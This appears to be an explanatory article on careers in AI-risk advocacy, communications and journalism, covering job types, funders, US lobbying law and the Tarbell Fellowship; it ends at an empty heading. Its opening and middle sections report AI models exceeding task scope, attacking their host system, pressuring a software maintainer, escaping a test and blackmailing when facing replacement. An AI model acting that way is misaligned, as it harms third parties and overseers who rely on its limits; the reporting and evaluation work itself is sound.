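# Careers in advocacy, communications and journalism on AI risk

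## What these jobs are and who employs people in them

Careers in advocacy, communications and journalism on AI risk are paid jobs in which people explain the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence to the public, or press governments and companies to act on them. Newsrooms, campaign groups, research institutes, government bodies and AI companies employ such people, and others are self-employed. Few build or test AI systems. They work mostly with material that others produce, such as safety test results, company documents and draft laws.

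AI risk means the possibility of severe harm from advanced AI. The term covers misuse (such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen), loss of human control over AI systems, and extreme concentration of power in the hands of whoever controls them. Many of these jobs also deal with present harms, such as harm to children who use chatbots.

Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is, partly because they interpret the tests differently. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps on their own, had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity exercise. One agent invented online identities and pressed a maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. Stokel-Walker asked two researchers about the incident for *Anthropic and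 OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute was unsurprised, saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions behind such incidents. In this case, AISI had switched on internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, pointed out that agents from several developers keep choosing routes nobody authorised, and that companies with billions of dollars at stake have failed to stop it.

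A year earlier, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) made a broader criticism. It compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, with past attempts to teach apes language, which excited many people but failed for lack of rigour. It argues that scheming research relies too much on anecdote and too little on control conditions to support strong claims that the danger is real or that it is not. The August incident is harder to dismiss than a staged scenario because the agent was dealing with a real person. But AISI found out-of-scope actions in only 10 of 122 runs, and some of the prompts contained errors.

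### How the field grew

Before 2023, a handful of writers brought AI risk to general readers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the journalist Kelsey Piper, at the news site Vox from 2018. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, written by Aaron Gertler for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours in April 2026, puts the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. These figures include researchers, so fewer people work in public-facing jobs.

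OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Campaigners soon had specific bills to work on. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB-1047, which would have required safety testing before a model's release, but the governor vetoed it seven months later. A narrower bill, SB-53, became law in September 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, advocacy groups helped get SB-1047 through the legislature, and the coalition they built made it possible to pass SB-53 quickly.

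By 2026 there was a small labour market for this work. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers to the field, estimated that about 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows that year and only around 300 as fellows in anything else. 80,000 Hours still describes advocacy as a niche in which a person without relevant experience may not find full-time work, but it also reports that advocacy organisations sometimes struggle to fill their posts. The people in short supply are those who have already worked in a legislature or a newsroom.

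80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The movement's donors fund much AI safety work, and the largest funder of that work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a Coefficient Giving staff member lists 80,000 Hours among the organisations it has funded. 80,000 Hours' job is to recruit people into the field, so its claim that the field badly needs them serves its own interest. Its warning that jobs are few runs against that interest, which makes the warning easier to trust.

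### Whom each worker answers to

Job titles vary a good deal between organisations. Sorting the jobs by whom the worker answers to is more consistent, because that person or group can change or stop a piece of work.

A reporter answers to an editor and, through the editor, to readers. In an ordinary week, a reporter on the AI beat (a standing assignment to cover artificial intelligence) might watch hearings, read bills and company documents, and call people who know more than they have said in public. The reporter then defends each claim to an editor before the story runs. The employer may be a specialist outlet, a trade publication or a general magazine, and the work can be one long article or several short items. For example, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the 4 December 2026 briefing of the specialist outlet Transformer, compared three proposals in Congress,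 each of which would set up a regulator with power to block dangerous models. The same edition had short items on that week's congressional hearings with the head of the chip maker Nvidia and on a White House deadline for AI companies to hire outside auditors.

Advocates work for a cause and answer to the leaders and funders of an organisation that serves it. They spend much of the week in meetings with legislators' staff, with allied groups that have to agree on a joint position, and with lawyers over the wording of a clause. "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages," one expert told 80,000 Hours. Much of their output carries no byline. It may be an amendment, a coalition letter, a two-page brief, or a few hundred phone calls from constituents. Insider advocacy tries to influence decisions through trusted, often private, relationships with officials or companies, while outsider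 advocacy tries to change the political pressure on those officials and companies through public campaigns, media and protest. Employers include the youth-led group Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which both worked on SB-53, and the Future of Life Institute, which also grades AI companies on their safety practices.

An institutional communicator works for an organization whose main business is something else, such as research, testing or building models. A typical week starts with a researcher's draft. The communicator shortens it, checks with the researcher that the short version is still true, writes captions and social media posts, prepares answers for journalists and waits for sign-off. In *Emma's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emma lists translation among the skills the job requires, because a communicator has to speak the language of researchers or philosophers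 and turn it into something another audience can follow. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, does this in its AI Safety Newsletter, which is for readers with no technical background. An August 2026 edition, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, explained how OpenAI models had got out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

An independent creator publishes video, audio or a newsletter under their own name and answers to an audience, and to sponsors if there are any. They spend the week reading, then writing or recording, then doing the chores of a small business. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, regularly works through system cards, the long documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through Anthropic's latest system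 card section by section and gave one part a heading few news editors would allow, "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

The format of someone's work doesn't reliably show which category their job belongs to. AI in Context looks like an independent video channel, but 80,000 Hours runs it, so its presenters are institutional communicators. The Center for AI Safety has a separate advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and two people with similar skills could have quite different jobs depending on which one employs them.

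### One safety test, handled four ways

On 21 July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports a different test. Models were given hacking exercises in which they had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, within stated rules. AISI counted it as cheating when a model went outside the task's scope or broke the rules, such as by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the system on which the model itself was running. A second language model read each run's reasoning and actions and marked the attempts to cheat. All five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat. When AISI asked them about it, they described the conduct as wrong in less than half of cases.

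AISI cautions that its use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive, and that models that called a forbidden action acceptable may have misunderstood the rules. The monitor probably missed some attempts, so the rates are lower bounds. More capable models showed no clear tendency to cheat more.

A reporter has to turn AISI's findings into a story by the deadline. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* gave the definition and the point about capability correctly. But it quoted nobody outside AISI, and it ran a picture caption saying that all the models had shown "some level of deception", a claim AISI had avoided. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gave the rates, which ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each model. Its headline doesn't convey that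 the monitor found nothing wrong in roughly nine runs out of ten, and it uses "cheated" where AISI wrote "attempted to cheat". AISI's staff check transcripts by hand and know of no case in which undetected cheating affected their published capability results.

Editors often write the headlines and captions, so a careful reporter's article can still run under a careless headline. Stokel-Walker took the usual precaution of consulting outside researchers who disagreed with each other, and the article still ran under a headline containing the word "rogue". Reporters may choose the angle and quote a critic who thinks the whole test is misconceived, but journalism's usual rules bar them from letting AISI or OpenAI approve the article and from campaigning for a bill it touches on.

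The advocate would start with a decision that somebody is about to make. Suppose a congressional office is drafting rules on the testing of new models. AISI warned that outside evaluators under pressure to work fast may not have time to check for cheating, and the evaluation group METR had ten business days of access for its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. An advocate could put those two facts on one page and ask for a minimum testing period. No professional code would require the advocate to mention that nine in ten runs were quiet, but legislative staff remember who misled them, and 80,000 Hours warns that even one badly run meeting can make other groups lose their access. The advocate must also keep to the organisation's agreed position, and if the employer is a US charity, tax law limits how much lobbying it can do.

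AISI's own communicators had the most say over the wording but have the least freedom to add to it. AISI declined requests for interviews about the August incident. Sometimes another organisation has the power to approve a text. METR (2026) opened its June summary on GPT-5.6 Sol with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because METR had received sensitive information. METR (2026) disclosed a looser arrangement for its Claude Opus 5.5 summary, in which Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR signed off on the final text. Readers of these notices can take the company's influence into account, but they cannot see what it changed.

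A communicator can also state a caveat clearly and still see it lost. By one account, this happened to an Anthropic study in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger says the team put the artificial set-up "front-and-centre" and that researchers should not necessarily be blamed for misreadings. That defence is fair, but it leaves open whether a team that expects a misreading should write differently.

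Independent creators have more freedom than the others, with no word limit and no employer to protect. A newsletter writer could compare AISI's figures with METR's and point out that they rank the models differently. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same test software, while in AISI's exercises GPT-5.4 cheated more. Both results can be right, because the two groups used different tasks and METR believes that the wording of prompts affects the rate, but together they don't support a claim about which company's model cheats most. Creators have to rely on published material, since AISI's transcripts are not public, and US advertising rules forbid them from hiding that a sponsor paid for a segment. Hardly anyone can stop them from publishing a piece, though subscribers can cancel afterwards and sponsors can decline to renew.

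## Where the salaries come from

Subscriptions and advertising fund a reporter's salary at an ordinary newspaper, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay their communicators from what they earn or raise from investors. Most other people in these jobs work for nonprofits funded by wealthy donors through grantmakers. There are few such donors, and US tax law restricts what their money can fund.

### The funders

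Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gets its money mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its staff usually seek out grantees, but they also keep an open call for field-building projects, including media, and aim to decide within three months. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the small grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date, lists Coefficient Giving's grants as ranging from $12,000 to $160 million.

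Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs the selection process for donors. In 2026 twelve part-time recommenders judged the applications, and the main round produced 115 recommended grants worth $63.13 million, an average of about $550,000. Tallinn is funding $34.10 million of that, and Moskovitz, who is new to the process, is funding $29.03 million. Campaigners have good reason to apply, because Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classed 86% of the previous year's roughly $34 million as AI funding.

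The Future of Life Institute is mainly an employer, but it also makes grants. Its money comes largely from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, gave it in 2021. Manifund lists eight grants that the institute made in 2025, totalling $7.08 million, and an open programme for people who make videos and other content about AI.

People without an organisation rely on smaller funds. In regranting, a platform gives an expert a budget to award without a committee's approval. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* describes budgets of $100,000 or more and grants of $5,000 to $50,000. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. One of the largest in 2025 was $60,000 for a blogging fellowship at the magazine Asterisk. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people changing careers,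 but its average grant is about $7,200. The site grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for its first $1 million and funded 33 of them.

Some funders issue one-off calls for proposals on a theme. In autumn 2026 Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited writers, among others, to propose work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers $10 million from ten foundations outside the effective altruism world. It is for projects in which workers, students or artists set the agenda, so it suits an organiser concerned with jobs or schools better than one concerned with loss of control. A nonprofit close to the AI safety movement also plans to spend $10 million on journalism (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*).

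AI companies employ communicators directly. OpenAI now also has a large charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a big stake in the company. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the foundation announced $50 million for 163 community groups, including local newsrooms. Manifund expects it to give another $250 million for AI safety in 2026 but has found no published list of those grants and no way to apply for one.

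Audience revenue is the only source that doesn't require a patron. A newsletter with 1,000 paying subscribers at $10 a month takes in $120,000 a year. The publishing platform Substack keeps 10%, which leaves $108,000 before card fees and tax. Gaining that many subscribers can take years, and many writers need a grant or a second job in the meantime.

The table sets out Manifund's figures for AI safety giving as a whole. Many are best guesses from public information.

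| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker for Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit shareholder in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund in the UK and Sweden | no figure | $100m |
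| SFF | Selection process for Tallinn and now Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Newer process modelled on SFF's | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders together | Includes BlueDot and Manifund | about $17m | about $53m |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025, of which Coefficient gave 72%. For 2026 they add up to about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share drops to 54%. These figures overstate the change a little, because Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics, and Longview has taken down the page that set its $200 million target. The totals also count some money twice, because one funder gave it to another to pass on.

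The field has fewer separate sources of money than its number of funders suggests. Moskovitz's money funds Coefficient, almost half of SFF's 2026 round and part of Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn's funds SFF and Lightcone Commons. A campaign group with grants from all three may not realize that it has only two backers.

No one can say reliably how much of the total reaches advocates, communicators and journalists, because the grant categories are too loose. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, the grant record of an organisation that places reporting fellows in newsrooms, lists Tallinn's $807,000 under training pipelines but some gifts of $10,000 to the same organisation under advocacy. It also shows that 89% of Tarbell's $26.0 million came from Coefficient.

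### Weiss-Blatt's map

Critics of the field have made its donors a political issue. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on tech culture, has spent years tracing the funding of groups that warn of AI catastrophe. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map of the funding put the total at about $2.88 billion.

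The number is plausible. Manifund's Trace database, which gathers grant data from public sources, covers $2.8 billion from more than 700 funders since 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. Anyone adding up this money has to start from the same published grant lists, so the two counts probably overlap a good deal and the match is weak confirmation.

But a sum of grants doesn't show how much was spent, because it combines many years and mixes promised money with payments. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* says that some recommendations on its list may never become grants. Money can also be counted twice when a grantee makes grants of its own. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot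 $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot became a grantmaker itself.

Not all of the money is for persuasion, either. Coefficient alone committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and much of that pays researchers who do no advocacy. A map of donors and grantees also leaves out newsroom payrolls, AI companies' own communications budgets, and what the industry spends against regulation. Funding totals can also be too low because funders do not publish every grant. Coefficient's public list omits the $160 million grant, its largest, and another of more than $70 million to the research group Redwood Research.

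Sacks's inference requires evidence that the spending, however large, changed what people think of AI, and the map contains no such evidence.

Coefficient has addressed a narrower concern, that a funder of AI policy might profit from the policies it pays for. In October 2026 it said that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) names the charity that will get the shares instead. The policy removes one motive for bias but doesn't change who chooses the grantees, which is closer to what Weiss-Blatt objects to. Astralis does more to address that objection. It pools money from more than a dozen donors, says that none of them dominates, and refuses gifts from major AI companies and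 their employees.

### What a grant may pay for

Under US tax law, donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3), an ordinary charity, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, but it can give a charity general support, and the charity may lobby within its own limit.

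By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what the charity does, which is a vague limit. Most charities can swap it for a fixed schedule by filing a one-page form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a choice known as the 501(h) election. The schedule works in bands, like income tax. For a charity that spends $3 million a year on its mission, the schedule works out as follows.

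| Part of the budget | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $1,500,000 | 5% | $75,000 |
| Total | | $300,000 |

A charity with a $300,000 lobbying allowance may spend up to a quarter of it, $75,000, on grassroots lobbying. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when its total spending is $17 million. A charity that exceeds its allowance pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that exceeds it by more than half over a four-year period normally loses its tax exemption.

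Staff time counts toward the limit. If an employee costs $150,000 a year and spends 40% of the time lobbying, that uses up $60,000, so five such people would exhaust the allowance of the $3 million charity. But the legal definition of lobbying is narrow, so the limit matters less than it first appears to. Direct lobbying means giving a legislator or a legislator's staff a view on specific legislation. Grassroots lobbying means giving the public such a view and urging them to act on it. A video asking viewers to call their senators about a named bill is grassroots lobbying, but one that only argues that AI could escape human control isn't lobbying at all. The one-page brief in the previous section, which asks a congressional office to write a minimum testing period into its draft, is direct lobbying, but the same request to an agency writing regulations under an existing law doesn't count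 as lobbying.

This is why a campaign group is often two organizations, a charity for research and public education and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying. Staff who work for both fill in timesheets. The charity is easier to fund because donors can deduct their gifts and foundations can give to it with few complications. The 501(c)(4) may therefore be short of money even when the two together look well funded.

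### Do funders favour research over advocacy?

Campaigners have complained for years that donors prefer to pay for research. They quote a figure of 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI governance, the field concerned with laws, institutions and company rules for AI. The figure comes from the head of the Center for AI Policy, who had a stake in the result because the group, a Washington lobbying organization, closed after most institutional donors turned it down.

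The count used organisations' public websites and some LinkedIn pages. Researchers, fellows and policy analysts were classed as researchers, and government relations, engagement and communications staff as advocates. Managers and support staff were split between the two groups in proportion to what their organisation did. The totals were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. The count left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors and people who recruit or raise money for the field. The list of names is not public, though the author offered to show it to some people who asked.

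Different assumptions change the ratio of researchers to advocates, but researchers still come out ahead. The count excludes ten of the author's colleagues at the Center for AI Policy, and including them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Adding the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, as researchers would raise it to 4.0. Researchers also do some advocacy. If each spends a tenth of the week on it and is half as effective per hour as a professional advocate, the ratio is about 2.8.

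The case for moving money from research to advocacy rests on an analogy with a building site. A surveyor who helps each builder work a little better is worth having on a site with a thousand builders, but a site with only two would gain more from a third builder. On this view advocates are the builders, because they get officials to act, while most governance research helps them only indirectly. The head of a French think tank, who makes a similar argument and admits to a similar interest in it, would like at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. They also object to funders rejecting a proposal because another group already "covers" an institution. Officials tend to take up an issue after hearing about it from several independent people, so some duplication is useful.

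Those who defend the present balance argue that a failed research grant wastes money, whereas a clumsy campaign can make AI safety a partisan cause or entrench a bad rule in law. Raising alarm without a concrete proposal can also backfire, because fear of AI has already helped to inspire new AI companies, including OpenAI. Officials consult some organisations because they seem technical and neutral, and those organisations may lose that access if they become more outspoken. Advocates reply that AI policy is already partisan, that there are now plenty of concrete proposals, and that a mature field has room for both neutral and outspoken organisations.

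The weakest part of the building-site analogy is its assumption that everyone already agrees on what to build. If nobody yet knows which testing rule would work, more people asking for one will not help much. The analogy fits better for proposals that have been ready for years, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The ratio also counts people rather than dollars, and it can't show why the imbalance exists. One possible explanation is grantmakers' taste. Another is that tax rules make research easier for foundations to fund. A third is that advocacy groups struggle to find people with experience in a legislature, as 80,000 Hours reported, and grants can't quickly increase the number of such people.

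The count also predates a surge in election money. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that donors who want AI regulated were putting money into the 2026 campaigns, partly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money if they don't coordinate with candidates. The industry had moved first with Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most AI regulation and started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it had reported no new donations in the latest quarter and described the safety PACs as a major funding force. Little of this money changes the staff ratio, because super PACs spend most of their money on advertising and much of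 the rest on consultants whose contracts end on election day.

### What this means for a job

Many nonprofit grants last about a year, and applying for the next one and waiting for a decision can take up months of it. SFF closed its 2026 main round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. A small group whose money runs out in December would apply in April, learn the result five months later, and then have three months to renew contracts or give notice. The organisers also admitted to confusion and delays in the 2026 round, said that some applications their evaluators had backed would not go forward, and cut the published total by about $1.4 million within two weeks. Some grants are longer, such as BlueDot's three years from Coefficient, but they go mostly to organisations that have already proved themselves.

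Small funders are less reliable than large ones. The Long-Term Future Fund used to give $5–6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, many of them to individuals. Its public records show 20 grants in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. People who had planned their year around the fund had to look for funding elsewhere. A successor has opened with about $1 million.

Matching funds add another condition. A donor promises to give one dollar for each dollar that others give, up to a limit, which encourages small donors and spreads the risk. For an employee, it means that part of next year's budget has not been raised yet. Tallinn's $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons depended on $10 million from other people. In a review on Manifund's page for Tarbell, the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch supports the organisation but dislikes both matching campaigns and hard fundraising among donors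 other than Coefficient, calling them "a sort of tragedy of the commons". He is presumably worried that charities with similar supporters spend effort competing for the same gifts. That may be right for the movement as a whole, but it is poor advice for a single employer, which would be safer with a second donor.

Because one donor dominates the field, an organization it turns down will find it hard to replace the money. Perhaps 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants, many of them know each other, and a rejection from the largest funder can discourage the rest. The Center for AI Policy's staff lost their jobs this way, although the funders may have had good reasons that they did not publish.

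The donor can also react to what people say in public, which matters more to a campaigner or writer than to an engineer. On 3 October 2026, days after announcing a grant to the researcher John Wentworth, SFF withdrew its recommendation, citing public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". SFF also says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Applying the second rule takes judgement, and people paid to raise an alarm will sometimes come close to breaking it.

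A job applicant can learn most of this before signing by asking how many months of salaries the employer has in the bank, what share of its funding comes from its largest donor, and when that grant ends.

### Money from the AI boom

Much more money may be coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that this is a projection that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so.

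The $40 billion is for all causes. If 1% of it went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, about what Coefficient gave in 2025. New donors have been slow to appear. The July 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. More money may also reach payrolls slowly, because someone has to choose the grants. SFF roughly doubled its estimate for the 2026 round and ran into delays.

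The new money also makes funding for critics of AI companies depend on how well those companies do. Stan's article describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming a derivative of AI valuations. An Anthropic shareholder who funds a campaign to slow AI development would lose money if the campaign worked. Some donors would gladly accept that loss, but an advocate paid by such a donor has reason to wonder which bills the donor will support. Coefficient's equity policy covers the companies it invests in and does not bind Anthropic employees who give privately.

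A crash in the AI industry would be a harder test of this funding. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI as well. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If Chen is right, the old and new donors would cut back in the same year, and even a group with several funders would find that they all had less to give. Another commenter suggested that this might be fine, since safety funding would matter less if AI had stalled, but someone on a one-year contract could still lose their income.

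In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, funded by Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, became one of the largest sources of AI safety money within months. When the exchange failed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Before Anthropic's listing, an Anthropic employee recalled that episode and advised people against making career decisions that were hard to reverse based on money that had not yet arrived.

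## Reporting on AI and the fellowships that pay for it

### The ordinary route

Reporters usually come to AI from another beat. They start on a business, technology, education or local desk, where they learn to find sources and read documents, and move to AI when it begins to change the subject they cover. In January Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation concerned with technology and society, named nine freelancers to a paid reporting residency, and most of their biographies follow this pattern. At least seven had worked for a newsroom. Lee V. Gaines covered education for public radio in Illinois and Indiana before taking up AI in schools. Marty Swant held staff jobs for over ten years, at Forbes, the Associated Press and several trade titles and newspapers, before going freelance. Jasmine Sun is an exception. She was a product manager at Substack and an AI policy researcher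 before writing a newsletter about Silicon Valley. Omidyar had asked for experienced freelancers, so the biographies are a better guide to where this route can lead than to how a beginner gets started.

There is more AI reporting to do than there used to be, but news organizations are cutting jobs. Pulitzer Center (2026), a nonprofit that funds journalism, says AI seemed a niche beat when it started its AI fellowships in 2022 and is now "a staple". Press Gazette (2026), a trade publication, found at least 3,434 journalism job cuts in the UK and US in 2025. About two-thirds were in the US, and the consumer publisher People Inc alone made 369 in two rounds (*Journalism job cuts 2025 tracked*). The tally includes some product and commercial staff, which inflates it a little, but it relies mainly on announcements by larger companies, and Press Gazette thinks the true figure is much higher.

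The cuts continued in 2026 and reached the kinds of desks where AI reporters work. In February the Washington Post proposed cutting a third of its staff. Future, which publishes TechRadar and Tom's Guide, proposed cutting 45 editorial jobs at its technology titles while creating 15 new ones, and the Wall Street Journal and Vox Media also laid people off. AI is part of the cause. Pew Research Center's *Washington Post implements mass layoffs* reports that the Post's executive editor, Matt Murray, cited a steep fall in online traffic amid the rise of generative AI, among other factors. A beginner who wants the AI beat will therefore likely compete with laid-off reporters who have ten years of published work.

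Pay is modest for most reporters. American reporters and news analysts earned a median of $60,280 a year as of May 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Freelancers can earn far less from the most demanding work. A writer paid $1 a word for a 4,000-word magazine investigation that takes two months would earn $4,000, or $24,000 a year at that pace, before expenses and tax. Omidyar Network acknowledged in an advertisement for an earlier residency that deep reporting of this kind "may not always pay the bills".

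Freelancers combine several sources of income. Aaron Mok, another of Omidyar's nine, sells features to newspapers and magazines and also writes for a daily AI newsletter. Varsha Bansal worked for two Indian business dailies, went freelance, and has since held a Pulitzer Center AI fellowship, a fellowship at Columbia University and the Omidyar residency. A reporter can evidently build a career out of funded posts, but has to apply for the next one every year or two.

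Some general journalism programmes pay beginners to learn the trade. The Allbritton Journalism Institute (2026) picked 12 people from more than 600 applicants for a two-year fellowship, during which they report for NOTUS, a Washington news site. Report for America (2026), which places reporters in local newsrooms, opened 70 positions in January and has more than 175 hosts. Neither programme focuses on AI, but both would give newcomers newsroom experience, which increasingly helps applicants for AI fellowships.

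### How the Tarbell Fellowship works

Among these schemes, the Tarbell Fellowship has the closest ties to the AI safety movement. It trains people over a summer and then pays them to work in a newsroom for nine months. Cillian Crosson founded it in 2022 after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit incubator. The first class, in 2023, covered a range of global problems, but since 2024 the fellowship has been only for AI reporting.

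Applications for the Tarbell Center's 2027–28 fellowship class closed on 22 November 2026. According to the center's *Fellowship* page, candidates do a work test in December or January and then interview with Tarbell. Newsrooms interview them in February or March, and the selection is final in late March. The course starts on 7 June, more than six months after the application deadline. Applicants have to satisfy both Tarbell, which looks for people who have thought hard about where AI is heading, and an editor, who presumably wants someone who can write a clean story on deadline.

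Applicants don't need to be journalists already. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025), the call for the previous class, listed experience in journalism, AI governance or technical research as a plus but required none of them. Nationality is a bigger barrier, because partner newsrooms are in the US, the UK and Hong Kong, and Tarbell warns that visa sponsorship is uncommon and needs the newsroom's approval.

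The class now in newsrooms began in June 2026 with ten weeks of training in the basics of AI and journalism, followed by a one-week summit in the San Francisco Bay Area. For the next class, the course is remote and full-time, with guest lectures and graded assignments, and fellows may not combine it with a graduate degree. Tarbell planned a lighter course for 2024, with about ten hours of study a week followed by two weeks in Oxford.

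The placement runs from September to May. The fellow joins the newsroom as a reporter, and its editors direct the work as they would for anyone else on the desk. Tarbell pays the stipend. Hosts have included the Guardian, Bloomberg, TIME, NBC News, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. Newsrooms have an obvious reason to take part, since they get an extra reporter with some training in AI at little cost. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticizes the donors behind the scheme, and OpenAI has complained to NBC about the arrangement.

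The terms have changed with every class.

| Class | Fellows | Training | Stipend | Senior stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 planned | Part-time course, two weeks in Oxford | Up to $50,000 | none listed |
| 2025 | 16 | Ten weeks, one week in San Francisco | Up to $50,000 | none listed |
| 2026 | 20 planned | Ten weeks, one week in the Bay Area | $60,000–80,000 | $90,000–110,000, for five or more years' experience |
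| 2027 | no figure | Nine weeks, one-week summit | $75,000–120,000 | $115,000–135,000, for at least seven years' experience |

The top ordinary stipend has more than doubled in three years. Even the lowest stipend for 2027 is about a quarter above the median pay for American reporters, although the host newsrooms are mostly in expensive cities such as New York, London and San Francisco. The senior rate is also higher than that of a well-known mid-career award. Wallace House's *Announcing the 2026-2027 Knight-Wallace Journalism Fellows* lists that award as $90,000, health insurance and help with relocation for an academic year at the University of Michigan.

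The fellowship began as a scheme for people early in their careers but now also tries to attract established reporters, so newcomers probably face stronger competition than the class of 2024 did. Even a successful fellow may have to take a pay cut to stay in journalism, because an ordinary staff job can pay less than the fellowship. Applicants may also want to ask what period a stipend covers. Tarbell described the 2024 figure as "pro rata", and if $50,000 was an annual rate, nine months would have paid $37,500.

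### Where fellows go afterwards

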